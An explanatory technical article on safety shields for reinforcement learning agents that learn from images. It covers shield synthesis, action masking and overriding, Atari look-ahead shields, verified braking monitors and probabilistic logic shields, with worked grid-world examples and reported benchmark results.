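# Safety shields for reinforcement learning agents that learn from pixels

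## Reinforcement learning from pixels and what a shield does

A safety shield sits between a reinforcement learning agent and its environment. It checks each action the agent proposes and blocks, replaces or reweights those it classifies as unsafe. Control theorists call it a safety filter. Researchers have tested shields on grid worlds, video games and simulated cars, and more recently on robots. Most of the theory assumes that the shield has access to the exact state of the environment. An agent that learns from pixels receives only images, so it matters a great deal where the shield gets its information about hazards.

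### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error as it acts on an environment. At each time step the agent picks an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward and some information about the new situation. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written $\pi$. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end, such as reaching a goal or running out of time. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of the return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, the sum of the rewards $r_t$ with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

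For example, an agent starts in the top-left corner of a walled room of 6 × 6 floor cells, at column 1 and row 1, facing east. The goal is a green cell in the opposite corner, (6, 6). Lava fills column 3 except for one gap at row 4. The agent can turn left, turn right or move one cell forward. The layout follows the Farama Foundation's *Lava Gap*, a test environment in the MiniGrid library. In *Lava Gap*, touching lava ends the episode with a reward of zero, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), so the reward is higher when the agent takes fewer steps.

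A shield can run during both training and evaluation. During training, the algorithm keeps changing the policy, and the agent explores by trying actions whose results it has little data on. An untrained agent without a shield will walk into the lava many times and learn from those deaths to stay out. In a simulator, the deaths do no harm. During evaluation, the experimenter freezes the policy and runs fresh episodes to measure it. Even then, an agent that only exploits what it has learned may choose an unsafe action, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

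### What one frame leaves out

The standard formal description of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a function $P$ giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function $R$. Given the current state, knowing more about the past would not improve a prediction of what comes next. With the layout fixed, the state of the lava room is the agent's column, row and heading, so 36 positions and 4 headings give 36 × 4 = 144 states.

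An observation is what the agent receives, and it may contain less information than the state. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds two components to a Markov decision process (MDP), a set of possible observations $\Omega$ and a rule $O$ that generates an observation from the hidden state, $o \sim O(s)$. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) illustrates the difference between state and observation with Atari 2600 games. The console's 128 bytes of memory hold the complete state of a game, but a player sees only the screen. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

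The usual remedy is to feed the network several recent frames at once. Hausknecht and Stone report no game among 49 standard Atari titles that stays partially observable once the agent has the last four frames. The alternative is to give the network memory through a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next. They showed such a network one frame at a time in a version of Pong where each frame had a 50% chance of being blank. It played well, and individual units in the recurrent layer came to respond to events such as the ball bouncing off a wall. On nine ordinary games, the recurrent network had no systematic advantage over one given stacked frames, but its performance fell less when frames were missing only during evaluation.

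Objects out of view cause the same problem over longer periods. If the camera moves with the agent, lava behind it drops out of the image, and four steps later it is gone from a stack of four frames too. Stacking is still common practice. For example, *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.minigrid_env*, which connects the reinforcement learning library MushroomRL to MiniGrid, keeps a history of four frames by default and has an option to render the default 7 × 7 view as a 56 × 56 colour image. A shield has the same limitations, and it cannot determine whether the next cell will be safe without knowing which way a hazard is moving.

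### Rule, model and allowed actions

To build a formal shield, an engineer needs a safety rule ("never enter lava") and a model of what actions lead to. From these a program computes a set of allowed actions for every state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the shield compactly as a function $\nabla : S \to 2^A$, from states to subsets of the actions. The shielded policy $\pi_\nabla$ must then meet two conditions:

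$$\pi_\nabla(s) \in \nabla(s), \qquad \pi(s) \in \nabla(s) \Rightarrow \pi_\nabla(s) = \pi(s).$$

With a shield, the agent picks only allowed actions and departs from its base policy (the rule it would follow without the shield) only when it has to.

Computing $\nabla$ requires looking ahead, because a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. Könighofer and colleagues describe the standard method, which works backwards from the unsafe states. It marks a state as dangerous if, whatever the agent does there, the environment has a response that leads to an unsafe or already marked state, and it repeats this until it finds no more. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield allows exactly those actions that keep the agent inside it. In the lava room, turning on the spot is always safe, so no floor cell is dangerous and checking the next cell is enough.

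Chance complicates this. Ruling out every conceivable accident may leave the agent with nothing to do, so many shields accept a small probability $\delta$ of a violation. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as

$$risk(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s'),$$

where $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy could achieve from $s'$. Suppose the floor of the lava room is slippery, and a forward move carries the agent one cell too far with probability 0.1. At (1, 2), facing east, a forward move ends at (2, 2) nine times in ten and in the lava at (3, 2) otherwise. From (2, 2) the agent could stay out of the lava for good, so the risk is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A shield with $\delta = 0.05$ forbids the move. The agent has to walk down column 1 and head east at row 4, where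 a skid lands it in the gap or beyond. Pranger and Könighofer saw the same effect on their own slippery lava grid, where the shield kept the agent at a distance from the lava that depended on the threshold.

The threshold $\delta$ bounds the risk of each decision on the assumption that the agent acts carefully afterwards, so the risk over a whole episode can be several times larger than $\delta$. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a short chain of states in which one action carries a 10% chance of disaster at every step and the other carries none. With a limit of 10% over four steps, the shield allows the risky action each time, because choosing the safe action from then on would keep the risk within the limit. An agent that takes the risky action four times in a row meets disaster with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%.

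### Masking and overriding

Engineers can put the shield before the agent's choice or after it. Placed before, it works as an action mask: it hands the agent the set

$$\sigma_{pre}(s) = \{a \in A : risk(s,a) \le \delta\},$$

and the learning algorithm gives everything outside that set zero probability. The final choice among safe actions stays with the agent. This requires a learning algorithm that accepts masks, and several popular ones, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and deep Q-learning, have such versions. If no action passes the test, Pranger and Könighofer's mask falls back to the least risky ones.

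Placed after the choice, the shield overrides:

$$\sigma_{post}(s,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } risk(s,a) \le \delta \\ f(s,a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ supplies the fallback action, which can be a fixed move such as braking, the least risky move available, or the safe move with the highest Q-value, the agent's estimate of long-run return. An override works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training, because the agent needs no information about the shield. The drawback is that during learning, the algorithm has to credit the outcome to either the action the agent chose or the one the shield put in its place. In both designs the shield is usually a wrapper, a layer of software around the environment that leaves the learning algorithm's code unchanged.

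### Penalties and cost constraints

The simplest of the older ways to discourage accidents is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever one happens. The agent then weighs accidents against everything else it earns. Suppose a short route through the slippery room reaches the goal 95% of the time for a reward of 0.95 and ends in lava otherwise, while a long route always succeeds for a reward of 0.80. With a penalty of 1 for lava, the short route is worth 0.95 × 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.85 on average, so a well-trained agent takes it. A penalty of 3 lowers that to 0.75, and the agent takes the long route instead. The designer can't work out how large the penalty should be from the rule "never enter lava" alone.

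A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two quantities apart. It adds a cost $c_t$, for example 1 on entering lava and 0 otherwise, and a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

With a constraint, the designer doesn't have to decide how much reward would offset touching lava. But the constraint applies to an average. Ignoring discounting, a policy that dies in one episode out of a hundred satisfies a limit of 0.01 expected deaths per episode, and the algorithm usually has to enter unsafe states during training to learn where they are. A shield acts on each decision from the first step of training, provided it already has a model to use.

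Experiments show that a penalty can fail to prevent accidents and, if it is large, can keep an agent from reaching the top score. On Pranger and Könighofer's lava grid, with a reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for lava, unshielded agents reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Agents with a mask, at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, had only a few accidents and reached high reward early. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) reports that in a 9 × 9 grid with bombs, an unshielded agent under a large penalty never reached the top score, while a shielded agent and an ordinary unshielded agent both did. These environments are small, Pranger and Könighofer average over five runs, and the shields had an exact model of the environment from the start. The penalised agents had to learn from accidents what the shields were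 given in advance, so the comparison measures the benefit of that information at least as much as the benefit of blocking actions.

### The classical guarantee

The 2018 AAAI conference paper by Alshiekh and colleagues is the usual starting point for shields in reinforcement learning. Its method converts a safety rule, written in temporal logic (a formal language for statements such as "always" and "in the next step"), into an automaton that enters an error state when a sequence of events breaks the rule. A second automaton, the abstraction, is a coarse model of the environment that has to allow for everything the real environment can do. The product of the two is a game in which the environment chooses what happens and the agent's side chooses actions. Solving the game yields the winning region.

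In their water tank example, the tank must stay below 100 litres, an open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and a valve once opened must stay open for three seconds. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above a level of 93 litres, because 94 litres plus a possible 6 would reach the limit. The threshold of 93 comes from solving a game with 602 states, so nobody had to write it into the rule.

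Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the real environment does nothing the abstraction excludes, a shield built this way never lets the agent break the rule, during or after training, whatever the learning algorithm does. In the lava room, the guarantee no longer holds if the shield's model puts the gap at row 4 and the gap is actually at row 5. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then force a violation.

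A shield's model can be learned from data instead of written by hand, but *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that relying on single best estimates of the probabilities introduces statistical error that can break the shield's guarantee. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep the agent out of a state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

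### One shielded step, and where the state comes from

A camera above the lava room captures 8 × 8 cells, including the wall. At 8 × 8 pixels per cell, the image is a 64 × 64 × 3 array of 12,288 numbers, each between 0 and 255. The rule is about lava ahead of the agent, but no entry in the array represents "lava" or "ahead". The lava at column 3, row 2, for example, is a block of 192 numbers that encode orange pixels.

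Suppose the agent stands at (2, 2) facing east, on a dry floor. From the image, the base policy assigns a probability of 0.7 to forward, 0.2 to right and 0.1 to left. The shield uses the state $s$ = (2, 2, east). Its model predicts that forward leads to (3, 2), which is lava, and that either turn keeps the agent in the same cell, so the allowed set is {left, right}. A mask removes forward and rescales the rest, giving right a probability of 0.67 and left 0.33. An override lets the policy sample an action first and, if that action is forward, executes a fallback action instead, such as a right turn. After the right turn, the agent faces south, the cell ahead is plain floor, and all three actions are allowed at the next step.

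The fallback keeps the agent alive but doesn't help it complete the task. If the base policy responds to the fallback's right turn by turning back to the left and proposing forward again, the agent will repeat this cycle in front of the lava until time runs out, never violating the safety constraint but never reaching the goal.

This step was easy because the shield had access to the state. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, the user writes a translation function that maps each observation to a state of the model. The function can copy the agent's coordinates if the observation contains them, but if the observation is an image, writing the function means solving a vision problem. For this cartoon room, a test for orange pixels would be enough because the programmer knows how the renderer draws lava, but shadows or a textured floor could make the test fail.

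Shielding theory also covers incomplete information. A shield can allow only actions that are safe in every state compatible with the observations, so it stops an agent from stepping forward if the agent cannot tell whether the gap or lava lies ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combined shields built from a partial model with deep reinforcement learning. The agents stayed safe during training and after the experimenters switched the shield off. But the method requires knowing which states are compatible with an observation, and this information is missing for raw camera images.

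Designers can get the state information a shield needs from three places. One is a simulator's memory, which holds the true state regardless of the agent's input. Alshiekh and colleagues used this source for the Atari game Seaquest. The agent received only colour images of the screen, while the shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of rescued divers from the simulator. The shielded agent broke neither of its two rules and scored as well as it did without the shield. Outside a simulator, the true state is seldom available to read.

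A recogniser can instead turn the image into a list of objects, such as an agent at (2, 2) facing east and lava at (3, 2). The written rule applies directly to this list, as long as the list is correct. Alternatively, the shield can use a latent state, which is a vector that a neural network produces by compressing images and their history. The network is often part of a world model that predicts what follows from each action. A latent state need not label objects such as lava, so the shield has to learn from examples which vectors lead to a violation.

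## Shields that read the simulator's true state

In a simulator, the agent and the shield can have different inputs. At each step the simulator holds the true state $s_t$ and renders an image $o_t$ from it. The agent chooses its action from the images alone, while the shield computes the allowed set $\nabla(s_t)$ from the state. If the camera in the lava room moved with the agent, the shield's input would still include lava behind the camera that the image omits. The shield also doesn't need to recognize lava visually, because the simulator stores each lava cell as an object labelled "lava".

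A shield that reads the simulator's true state takes very little code. Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* includes a wrapper named `NoDeath`, which checks the simulator's grid before every step to see whether the agent is about to walk into a deadly cell in front of it. If so, `NoDeath` allows the move, keeps the episode going and subtracts a penalty. Changing the wrapper to block the move would make it a shield with a one-step look-ahead, regardless of what images the agent received.

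Looking one step ahead is often not enough, and looking further requires a model of the game. The Seaquest shield of Alshiekh and colleagues used a model made for that game, but most Atari games have no such model.

### Safety rules for Atari games

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) uses the emulator, the program that imitates the console, as the shield's model of the game. The shield runs the game forward from the current moment, checks what happens, and then returns to that moment. The prediction is exact because the same program produces the real next frame.

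Giacobbe and colleagues first had to write the safety rules, 43 of them for about 30 games. Each rule $\varphi$ is a labelling function $L_\varphi : S \to \{\text{safe}, \text{unsafe}\}$. Such a function could read the console's memory, but it was hard to work out what the bytes meant even for simple rules, so they used the life counter, the score and the screen instead. The most common rule labels a state unsafe when the life counter drops. In Boxing, where an opponent wins by a knockout after 100 hits, the rule adds up the negative rewards and labels the state unsafe at −100. In Assault, firing too often overheats the gun and loses the player a life. The life counter drops in the same way for any other death, so the rule has to look for pixels of particular colours at particular places on the screen.

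The pixel rules took the most work and were the most prone to mistakes. A shield with full access to a simulator may therefore still have to process images. That access lets the shield apply the test to frames the agent has not reached yet, but if the test is wrong, the shield will enforce the wrong rule even when its predictions are exact.

Some rules are much harder to keep than others. Giacobbe and colleagues call a rule shallow if the agent could always have avoided a violation by acting differently at most 10 frames earlier. Overheating is shallow, since the agent only has to stop firing. They call a rule minimal if an agent must keep it to score even 10% of the human reference level. Hitting at least one pin in Bowling is an example. Under a harder Bowling rule, every throw that isn't a strike is unsafe.

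### How often trained agents broke the rules

Giacobbe and colleagues tested seven sets of already trained agents without a shield. The sets covered five learning algorithms. They started each game from 30 different positions, which they created by having the agent do nothing for a varying number of moves. An agent satisfied a rule only if it never broke that rule in any of the 30 runs.

Of the 301 combinations of agent and rule, 72 (24%) passed. Every agent broke 24 of the 43 rules at least once, and only four rules were never broken. In most combinations, the agent kept the rule in nearly every run or almost none.

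Agents with higher scores tended to be safer (the correlation was 0.69), but all of them overheated the gun in Assault. Overheating is easy to avoid, so the failure probably has more to do with what the reward encourages than with skill. The 24% is not an accident rate, because Giacobbe and colleagues call their choice of rules highly subjective, and a rule that requires a strike every time measures excellence more than safety.

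### What a look-ahead of five steps changed

The shield searches up to a fixed horizon of $H$ steps, which Giacobbe and colleagues call the prescience bound. An action passes if at least one continuation of that length keeps clear of unsafe states:

$$\nabla_H(s) = \{a : \text{some } H\text{-step path from } s \text{ starts with } a \text{ and visits only safe states}\}.$$

A path that reaches the end of the game early also counts, provided nothing unsafe happened on the way. At each step the procedure runs as follows:

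1. The base policy scores the available actions, and the shield tries the favourite first.
2. The emulator plays ahead with the base policy in control. If all the predicted states are safe, the favourite goes through.
3. If the shield finds a violation, it rolls the emulator back and tries other sequences of actions.
4. The agent executes the highest-scoring action that has a safe continuation. If no action has one, the base policy's original choice goes through.

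In Freeway, for example, the player must get a bird across several lanes of traffic. When moving up would get the bird hit by a car, the shield blocks "up" and substitutes the safe action the agent scored highest, which keeps the replacement as close as possible to what the agent has learned.

A full search takes a lot of computation. An Atari game has up to 18 actions, so five steps allow as many as $18^5$, or about 1.9 million, sequences. In practice, the base policy's plan is usually safe, and when it is, the search stops there. The shield also stores unsafe paths from one step to the next. In the worst case, the search still grows exponentially with the horizon.

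With a look-ahead of $H = 5$ steps, two of the agents, trained with DQN and its later relative IQN, kept all the shallow rules without further training. Three steps were enough for the simple rules that agents had broken. The shield also helped with some harder rules that an agent had almost kept without it. But the DQN agent broke 26 of the 43 rules in every run, both with and without the shield, and the IQN agent broke 21.

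Average scores rose only marginally. Giacobbe and colleagues suggest that ordinary training leaves the violations in place because an agent gains little reward by avoiding them. They added the shield to agents that were already trained, so the experiment provides no evidence about learning with a shield. It also relied on games that were deterministic after the opening moves. Many Atari experiments make the console repeat the previous action at random, often with a probability of 25% per frame. A single predicted future would then no longer be exact, and the shield would also have to check the possible repeats.

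### A hazard beyond the horizon

A fixed horizon can fail in a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 7. Cell 0 is dry floor, cells 1 to 6 are ice, and cell 7 is lava. On ice, the agent slides one cell towards the lava at every step, whatever action it picks. It can stay safe on cell 0 by turning on the spot forever, so its only possible mistake is stepping onto the ice.

| Agent's cell | Cell reached five steps later | What the five-step shield does |
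|---|---|---|
| 0, proposing forward | 5 | Allows the move |
| 1 | 6 | Allows every action |
| 2 | 7 (lava) | Finds no safe action and lets the base policy's choice through |

The shield detects the lava when the agent is on cell 2, two steps too late for blocking an action to help. With a horizon of seven, the shield would have stopped the agent on cell 0. In general, $H$ must be at least the number of steps from the last avoidable mistake to the violation, counting the mistake itself.

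The backward method from the previous section works for a corridor of any length. It marks cell 6 as dangerous because every action there ends in lava, then marks cell 5, and so on down to cell 1. It therefore forbids the step from cell 0 into cell 1. However, the method needs a complete list of states and transitions.

Missing pins in the Atari game Bowling is an example of the same problem. The throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames before the ball passes the pins, too long a gap for exhaustive search to cover. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) instead looks ahead with a learned world model and uses safety critics to estimate what happens after the look-ahead ends.

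### Generating the model from the environment

Pranger and Könighofer wrote software that automatically lists every state of a small grid world. One part, MiniGridSafe, extends MiniGrid with slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat, and other moving characters. The other part, tempestpy, is a Python library that computes shields using Tempest, a tool based on a probabilistic model checker. A probabilistic model checker calculates the probability of an event in a formal model.

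The user's training script calls `write_prism()`, which translates the environment into PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic models. The script passes this model to a `ShieldFactory`, along with a query such as `Pmin=? [F "AgentLava"]` for the lowest achievable probability of ever ending up in lava. The factory uses the answers to compute the risk of every action in every state once, before training starts. The user sets the threshold $\delta$, and a `PreShieldWrapper` around the environment gives the learning algorithm one true or false value per action at each step.

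In the slippery lava room, moving forward from (1, 2) while facing east has a risk of 0.1. The mask for left, right and forward is (true, true, false) with $\delta = 0.05$ and (true, true, true) with $\delta = 0.1$. The stored risks don't depend on $\delta$, so an experimenter can try another threshold without repeating the model checking.

The query can reintroduce a fixed horizon. One of Pranger and Könighofer's code samples uses `F<=15`, which counts only violations within 15 steps and would miss the lava at the end of a longer ice corridor. Their experiments used queries without a limit. Könighofer and colleagues explain that a limit can still be useful because an event with a tiny probability at every step becomes certain over unlimited time. Every action then has a risk of 1. When no action passes, the fallback in tempestpy allows the least risky ones, but here all the actions would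 tie, so the mask would block nothing.

### Thresholds and results

Pranger and Könighofer trained agents with PPO, either unshielded or with a mask, and averaged five runs for each setting. The previous section describes their results on the slippery lava grid, where they used thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. In their second environment, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a blue adversary. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught and −0.01 for every step.

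For the second environment, Pranger and Könighofer set $\delta = 0$. The software modelled the adversary as always making the worst possible move for the agent, though the adversary in their illustration follows a fixed patrol. The shield may therefore have blocked moves that would have been safe against the patrol. The shielded agent still learned quickly to reach the goal and kept away from the adversary. The unshielded agent's reward stayed low, and the adversary kept capturing it throughout training. They report the results as learning curves with standard deviations, so the size of the difference is hard to state more exactly.

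A threshold of zero can also reduce reward. Könighofer and colleagues used Tempest to shield a simulated delivery drone in a grid where wind pushed it off course with 5% probability. They looked 20 steps ahead and compared thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes, but the agents with a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded agent or the one with a threshold of zero. The agent with a threshold of zero took a long detour around a building.

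In the extreme case, the shield makes the task impossible. In TU Graz's *Model Checking SS25 Assignment 11* (2025), a university exercise built on an earlier version of the same tools, students find settings at which the shield completely blocks the agent from the goal, and then settings at which it keeps the agent out of the lava. Blocking can occur in the lava room if a forward move lands one cell to the side of its target with probability 0.1. The agent at (2, 4), facing the gap, then ends up in lava one time in ten when it tries to cross. Any threshold below 0.1 forbids this crossing, which is the only route to the goal.

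### Images or symbols

MiniGrid's symbolic observations are easy to mistake for images. By default, the agent receives a 7 × 7 × 3 array in a field called `image`, but the three numbers for each cell are codes for the object's type, colour and state. The Farama Foundation warns in the documentation that "these values are not pixels". `ImgObsWrapper` doesn't change this, since it only removes the other fields. To get pixels, the experimenter has to add `RGBImgPartialObsWrapper`, which increases the agent's view from 147 numbers to 9,408, or its full-view counterpart.

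The body text of Pranger and Könighofer's paper gives the learning algorithm, rewards and thresholds but not the observation format. Their results are evidence that exact masks help in small grid worlds, but they can't be counted as evidence about learning from pixels, because an agent that receives a code for "lava" in each cell doesn't need to learn what lava looks like.

The same shield could protect an agent that learns from images, as long as the wrapper reads the state before the simulator renders it. This condition matters in the general version of tempestpy, where the wrapper translates the agent's observation into a model state. In MiniGridSafe, the model and the environment already match, so the user doesn't have to write that translation. The masks would be identical for both kinds of agent, but learning from pixels might take much longer.

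### Losing the true state at deployment

A shield that reads the true state has the advantage of making no recognition errors while the agent learns. Könighofer and colleagues add that shielded agents often need fewer samples, particularly when rewards are rare, because they don't spend time in unsafe parts of the environment. They also mention a possible drawback, since visits to unsafe states can help an agent generalise. Accidents in a simulator hurt nobody, so avoiding them is useful mainly if it speeds up training or produces a better agent.

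The shield stops working when the agent leaves the simulator, because nothing can look up the allowed set $\nabla(s_t)$ without $s_t$. Bounded prescience is even harder to use there, since it needs a copy of the world that it can run ahead and rewind. The software may not warn that the shield is missing. SB3-Contrib's *Maskable PPO*, the documentation for a widely used masked version of PPO, notes that masks are optional outside learning, so the trained network will run without them.

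The agent may also have learned to depend on the shield's extra information. Suppose the lava room is dark, so the images show neither the lava nor the gap, and the gap is in a different row each episode. An agent with memory can learn to stand in column 2, face east and try to move forward. If the mask blocks the move, the agent goes down one row and tries again. With an exact shield, this routine finds the gap every time and earns a high reward. Without the shield, the agent walks into the lava on its first try unless the gap is in that row, because the mask was its only source of information about where the lava was.

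Carr and colleagues removed a shield without losing safety, but their method requires information about which states fit each observation. A 2025 method by Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall has a similar requirement. *Probabilistic Shielding*, the documentation for an implementation of it, recommends the method when the safety dynamics, or a cautious approximation of them, are known.

The objection does not apply to an agent that will only ever play a game in its emulator. It is weaker in a warehouse where ceiling sensors track every vehicle, because the shield can use the sensors' measurements, though these contain errors, while the agent uses its own camera. The objection holds for a robot that has only its camera. Even then, the simulator can supply correct labels for training an image recogniser, and engineers can use a shield that reads the true state as a benchmark for one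 that has to find the lava in the picture.

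## Shields that reason over objects recognised in the image

A robot with only a camera can still follow a written safety rule if its shield uses a recogniser. The shield then has two stages. The recogniser $\psi$, a neural network, maps the image $o_t$ to a list of objects or facts, and a logical test $\varphi$ accepts or rejects each action given that list:

$$\nabla(o_t) = \{a \in A : \varphi(\psi(o_t), a) = \text{true}\}.$$

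Engineers can verify $\varphi$ without reference to pixels. The recogniser only has to find objects that matter for safety, because the base policy still receives the whole image and can learn about goals and rewards from it. But if the recogniser misses the lava at (3, 2), $\varphi$ lets an agent at (2, 2) step into it, even if $\varphi$ has been proved correct.

### A detector and a proved braking rule

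Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, combined an object detector with a rule that they had verified by computer. To train the detector, they used a program to paste one picture of each safety-relevant object onto a background at random positions and angles. The program recorded where it pasted each object, so nobody had to label the images. According to an earlier version of the paper (2020), the detector estimates the probability that an object of each type has its centre at each point of a reduced image, then lists the local peaks above a threshold. The list therefore omits a hazard whose peak falls even slightly below the threshold.

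The rule applies to a hybrid system, meaning one in which a controller makes decisions at separate moments while objects move continuously in between. Hunt and colleagues state safety in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for such systems:

$$init \rightarrow [\{ctrl; plant\}^*]\, safe.$$

The formula means that if the system starts in a state satisfying $init$, and then repeatedly takes any action that $ctrl$ permits and moves according to the differential equations in $plant$, it always satisfies $safe$. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof before training. Engineers use the proved formula to derive a controller monitor $\varphi$, which is a test on the current positions and the proposed action.

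Hunt and colleagues illustrate the idea with a point that moves along a line and must not hit an obstacle. Let $d$ be the measured distance, $v$ the speed, $B$ the strongest braking, $T$ the longest time between decisions and $\epsilon$ an allowance for error in the distance. The monitor accepts an acceleration $a$ only if

$$2B(d - \epsilon) > v^2 + (a + B)(aT^2 + 2Tv).$$

Dividing the right-hand side by $2B$ gives the distance covered during $T$ at acceleration $a$ plus the distance needed to stop afterwards. The shield therefore allows an action if full braking at the next decision would still stop the agent in time.

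For example, suppose a robot moves at 2 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s², decides every half second and allows 0.2 m for error. Coasting for half a second and then braking to a stop takes 2 m. Accelerating at 1 m/s² for that half second before braking takes about 2.7 m. At a measured distance of 2.5 m, the monitor accepts coasting and rejects acceleration. If the detector had overestimated the distance by 0.6 m, the obstacle would be only 1.9 m away, and coasting would leave the robot 0.9 m from it when it needs 1 m to stop.

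When the monitor rejects an action, the shield replaces it with a safe one chosen at random. Hunt and colleagues prove that the best policy in the shielded environment is also the best among the safe policies of the original one, so this replacement doesn't lower the reward a safe agent could eventually reach.

### What the safety proof assumes

The proof of safety relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety, and still holds after every permitted action and the motion that follows. The invariant therefore holds for the whole run. In the example above, the invariant is having enough room to brake.

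Hunt and colleagues need four assumptions:

1. The detector places every relevant object within a distance $\epsilon$ of its true position.
2. The agent starts in a safe state, and every state it can reach through safe actions offers at least one more safe action.
3. The model of the environment includes every movement that can really happen.
4. The model of the agent's controls includes every effect that its actions can really have.

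They acknowledge that the first assumption is weak. They know of no method for verifying that a detector's errors stay within $\epsilon$, and of no compelling evidence that errors of this type cover all the ways detectors fail. An obstacle that the detector misses has no measured position, so a larger $\epsilon$ wouldn't help. The theorem itself guarantees that the *detected* state stays safe. The margin $\epsilon$ extends this guarantee to the real objects, but only to those the detector has found.

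The third and fourth assumptions take work to satisfy, because each new type of environment needs its own verified model. No algorithm can verify every hybrid system, and Hunt and colleagues say the task is difficult in practice. Running the finished shield takes much less work, because checking an action means evaluating one formula, and detectors of the type they used process 52 to 142 images per second.

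### Benchmark results with the verified shield

Hunt and colleagues compared PPO with and without the shield in four simple environments. In XO, the agent collects X shapes and must avoid O shapes. In the cruise control task, a car follows another without hitting it or falling too far behind. In the third, the agent must reach a goal among obstacles. In the fourth, called pointmesses, the agent earns reward by collecting messes. Hitting an obstacle replaces it with new messes, so an agent could gain reward by crashing into obstacles and cleaning up.

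| Environment | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, shielded | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO | 10 | 14.5 | 14,108 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Goal finding | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Pointmesses | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

The values are medians over at least four runs. The shielded agent took no unsafe actions from the start of training, even though it read no positions from the simulator. In XO, the detector located only the agent and the O shapes, so the policy had to learn about the X shapes from the image. The shielded agent earned much more reward than the other agent in two environments and about the same in the rest, where both struggled to learn the task.

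The vision problem was easy, though, because the detector had to find flat shapes that look the same in every image, and it was trained on pictures of those same shapes. In the three environments with continuous motion, the shield also got speed and heading from separate sensors, so it did not have to estimate motion from a single frame. The zeros are good evidence that the design works when its assumptions hold, but they are little evidence of how often the first assumption would fail with real camera images.

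### Reweighting actions by their probability of being safe

A recogniser usually outputs probabilities, and a shield that accepts or rejects has to round them. If the estimated probability of fire is 0.6 above the agent and 0.4 to its right, rounding turns these into certain fire above and no fire to the right. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, keep the probabilities and use them to adjust the policy:

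$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s, a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

Here $s$ is the agent's input, which may be an image, and $\pi^+$ is the shielded policy. $P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)$ comes from a program in ProbLog, a language for logical rules with probabilities attached. In one example, a recogniser gives an 80% probability of an obstacle in front of a car, and a rule gives a 90% probability of a crash if the car accelerates towards an obstacle. The probability that accelerating is safe is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

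In the lava room example, suppose the agent is at (2, 2) facing east, with base probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for forward, right and left. The recogniser assigns a probability of 0.9 to lava in the cell ahead, so forward has a safety of 0.1. The program gives each turn a safety of 0.95 to allow for other accidents. Multiplying each base probability by the action's safety gives 0.07, 0.19 and 0.095, which add up to 0.355. Dividing by this sum gives a shielded policy of about (0.20, 0.54, 0.27).

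The agent still steps forward one time in five, because the formula removes an action only if its estimated safety is exactly zero. A mask that treated anything below 0.5 as unsafe would have removed the forward action. If the lava is really there, an agent that visited this cell three times, facing east each time, would have a 48% chance of walking into it.

Suppose the recogniser misses the lava, so forward has a safety of 0.95, like the two turns. The equal factors cancel, and the shielded policy is the same as the base policy, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The agent walks into the lava 70% of the time. The shield's estimate that the next action will be safe rises from 0.78 to 0.95, so nothing in its output reveals the error. The factors also cancel if all actions are equally dangerous, because only differences in safety between actions affect the result.

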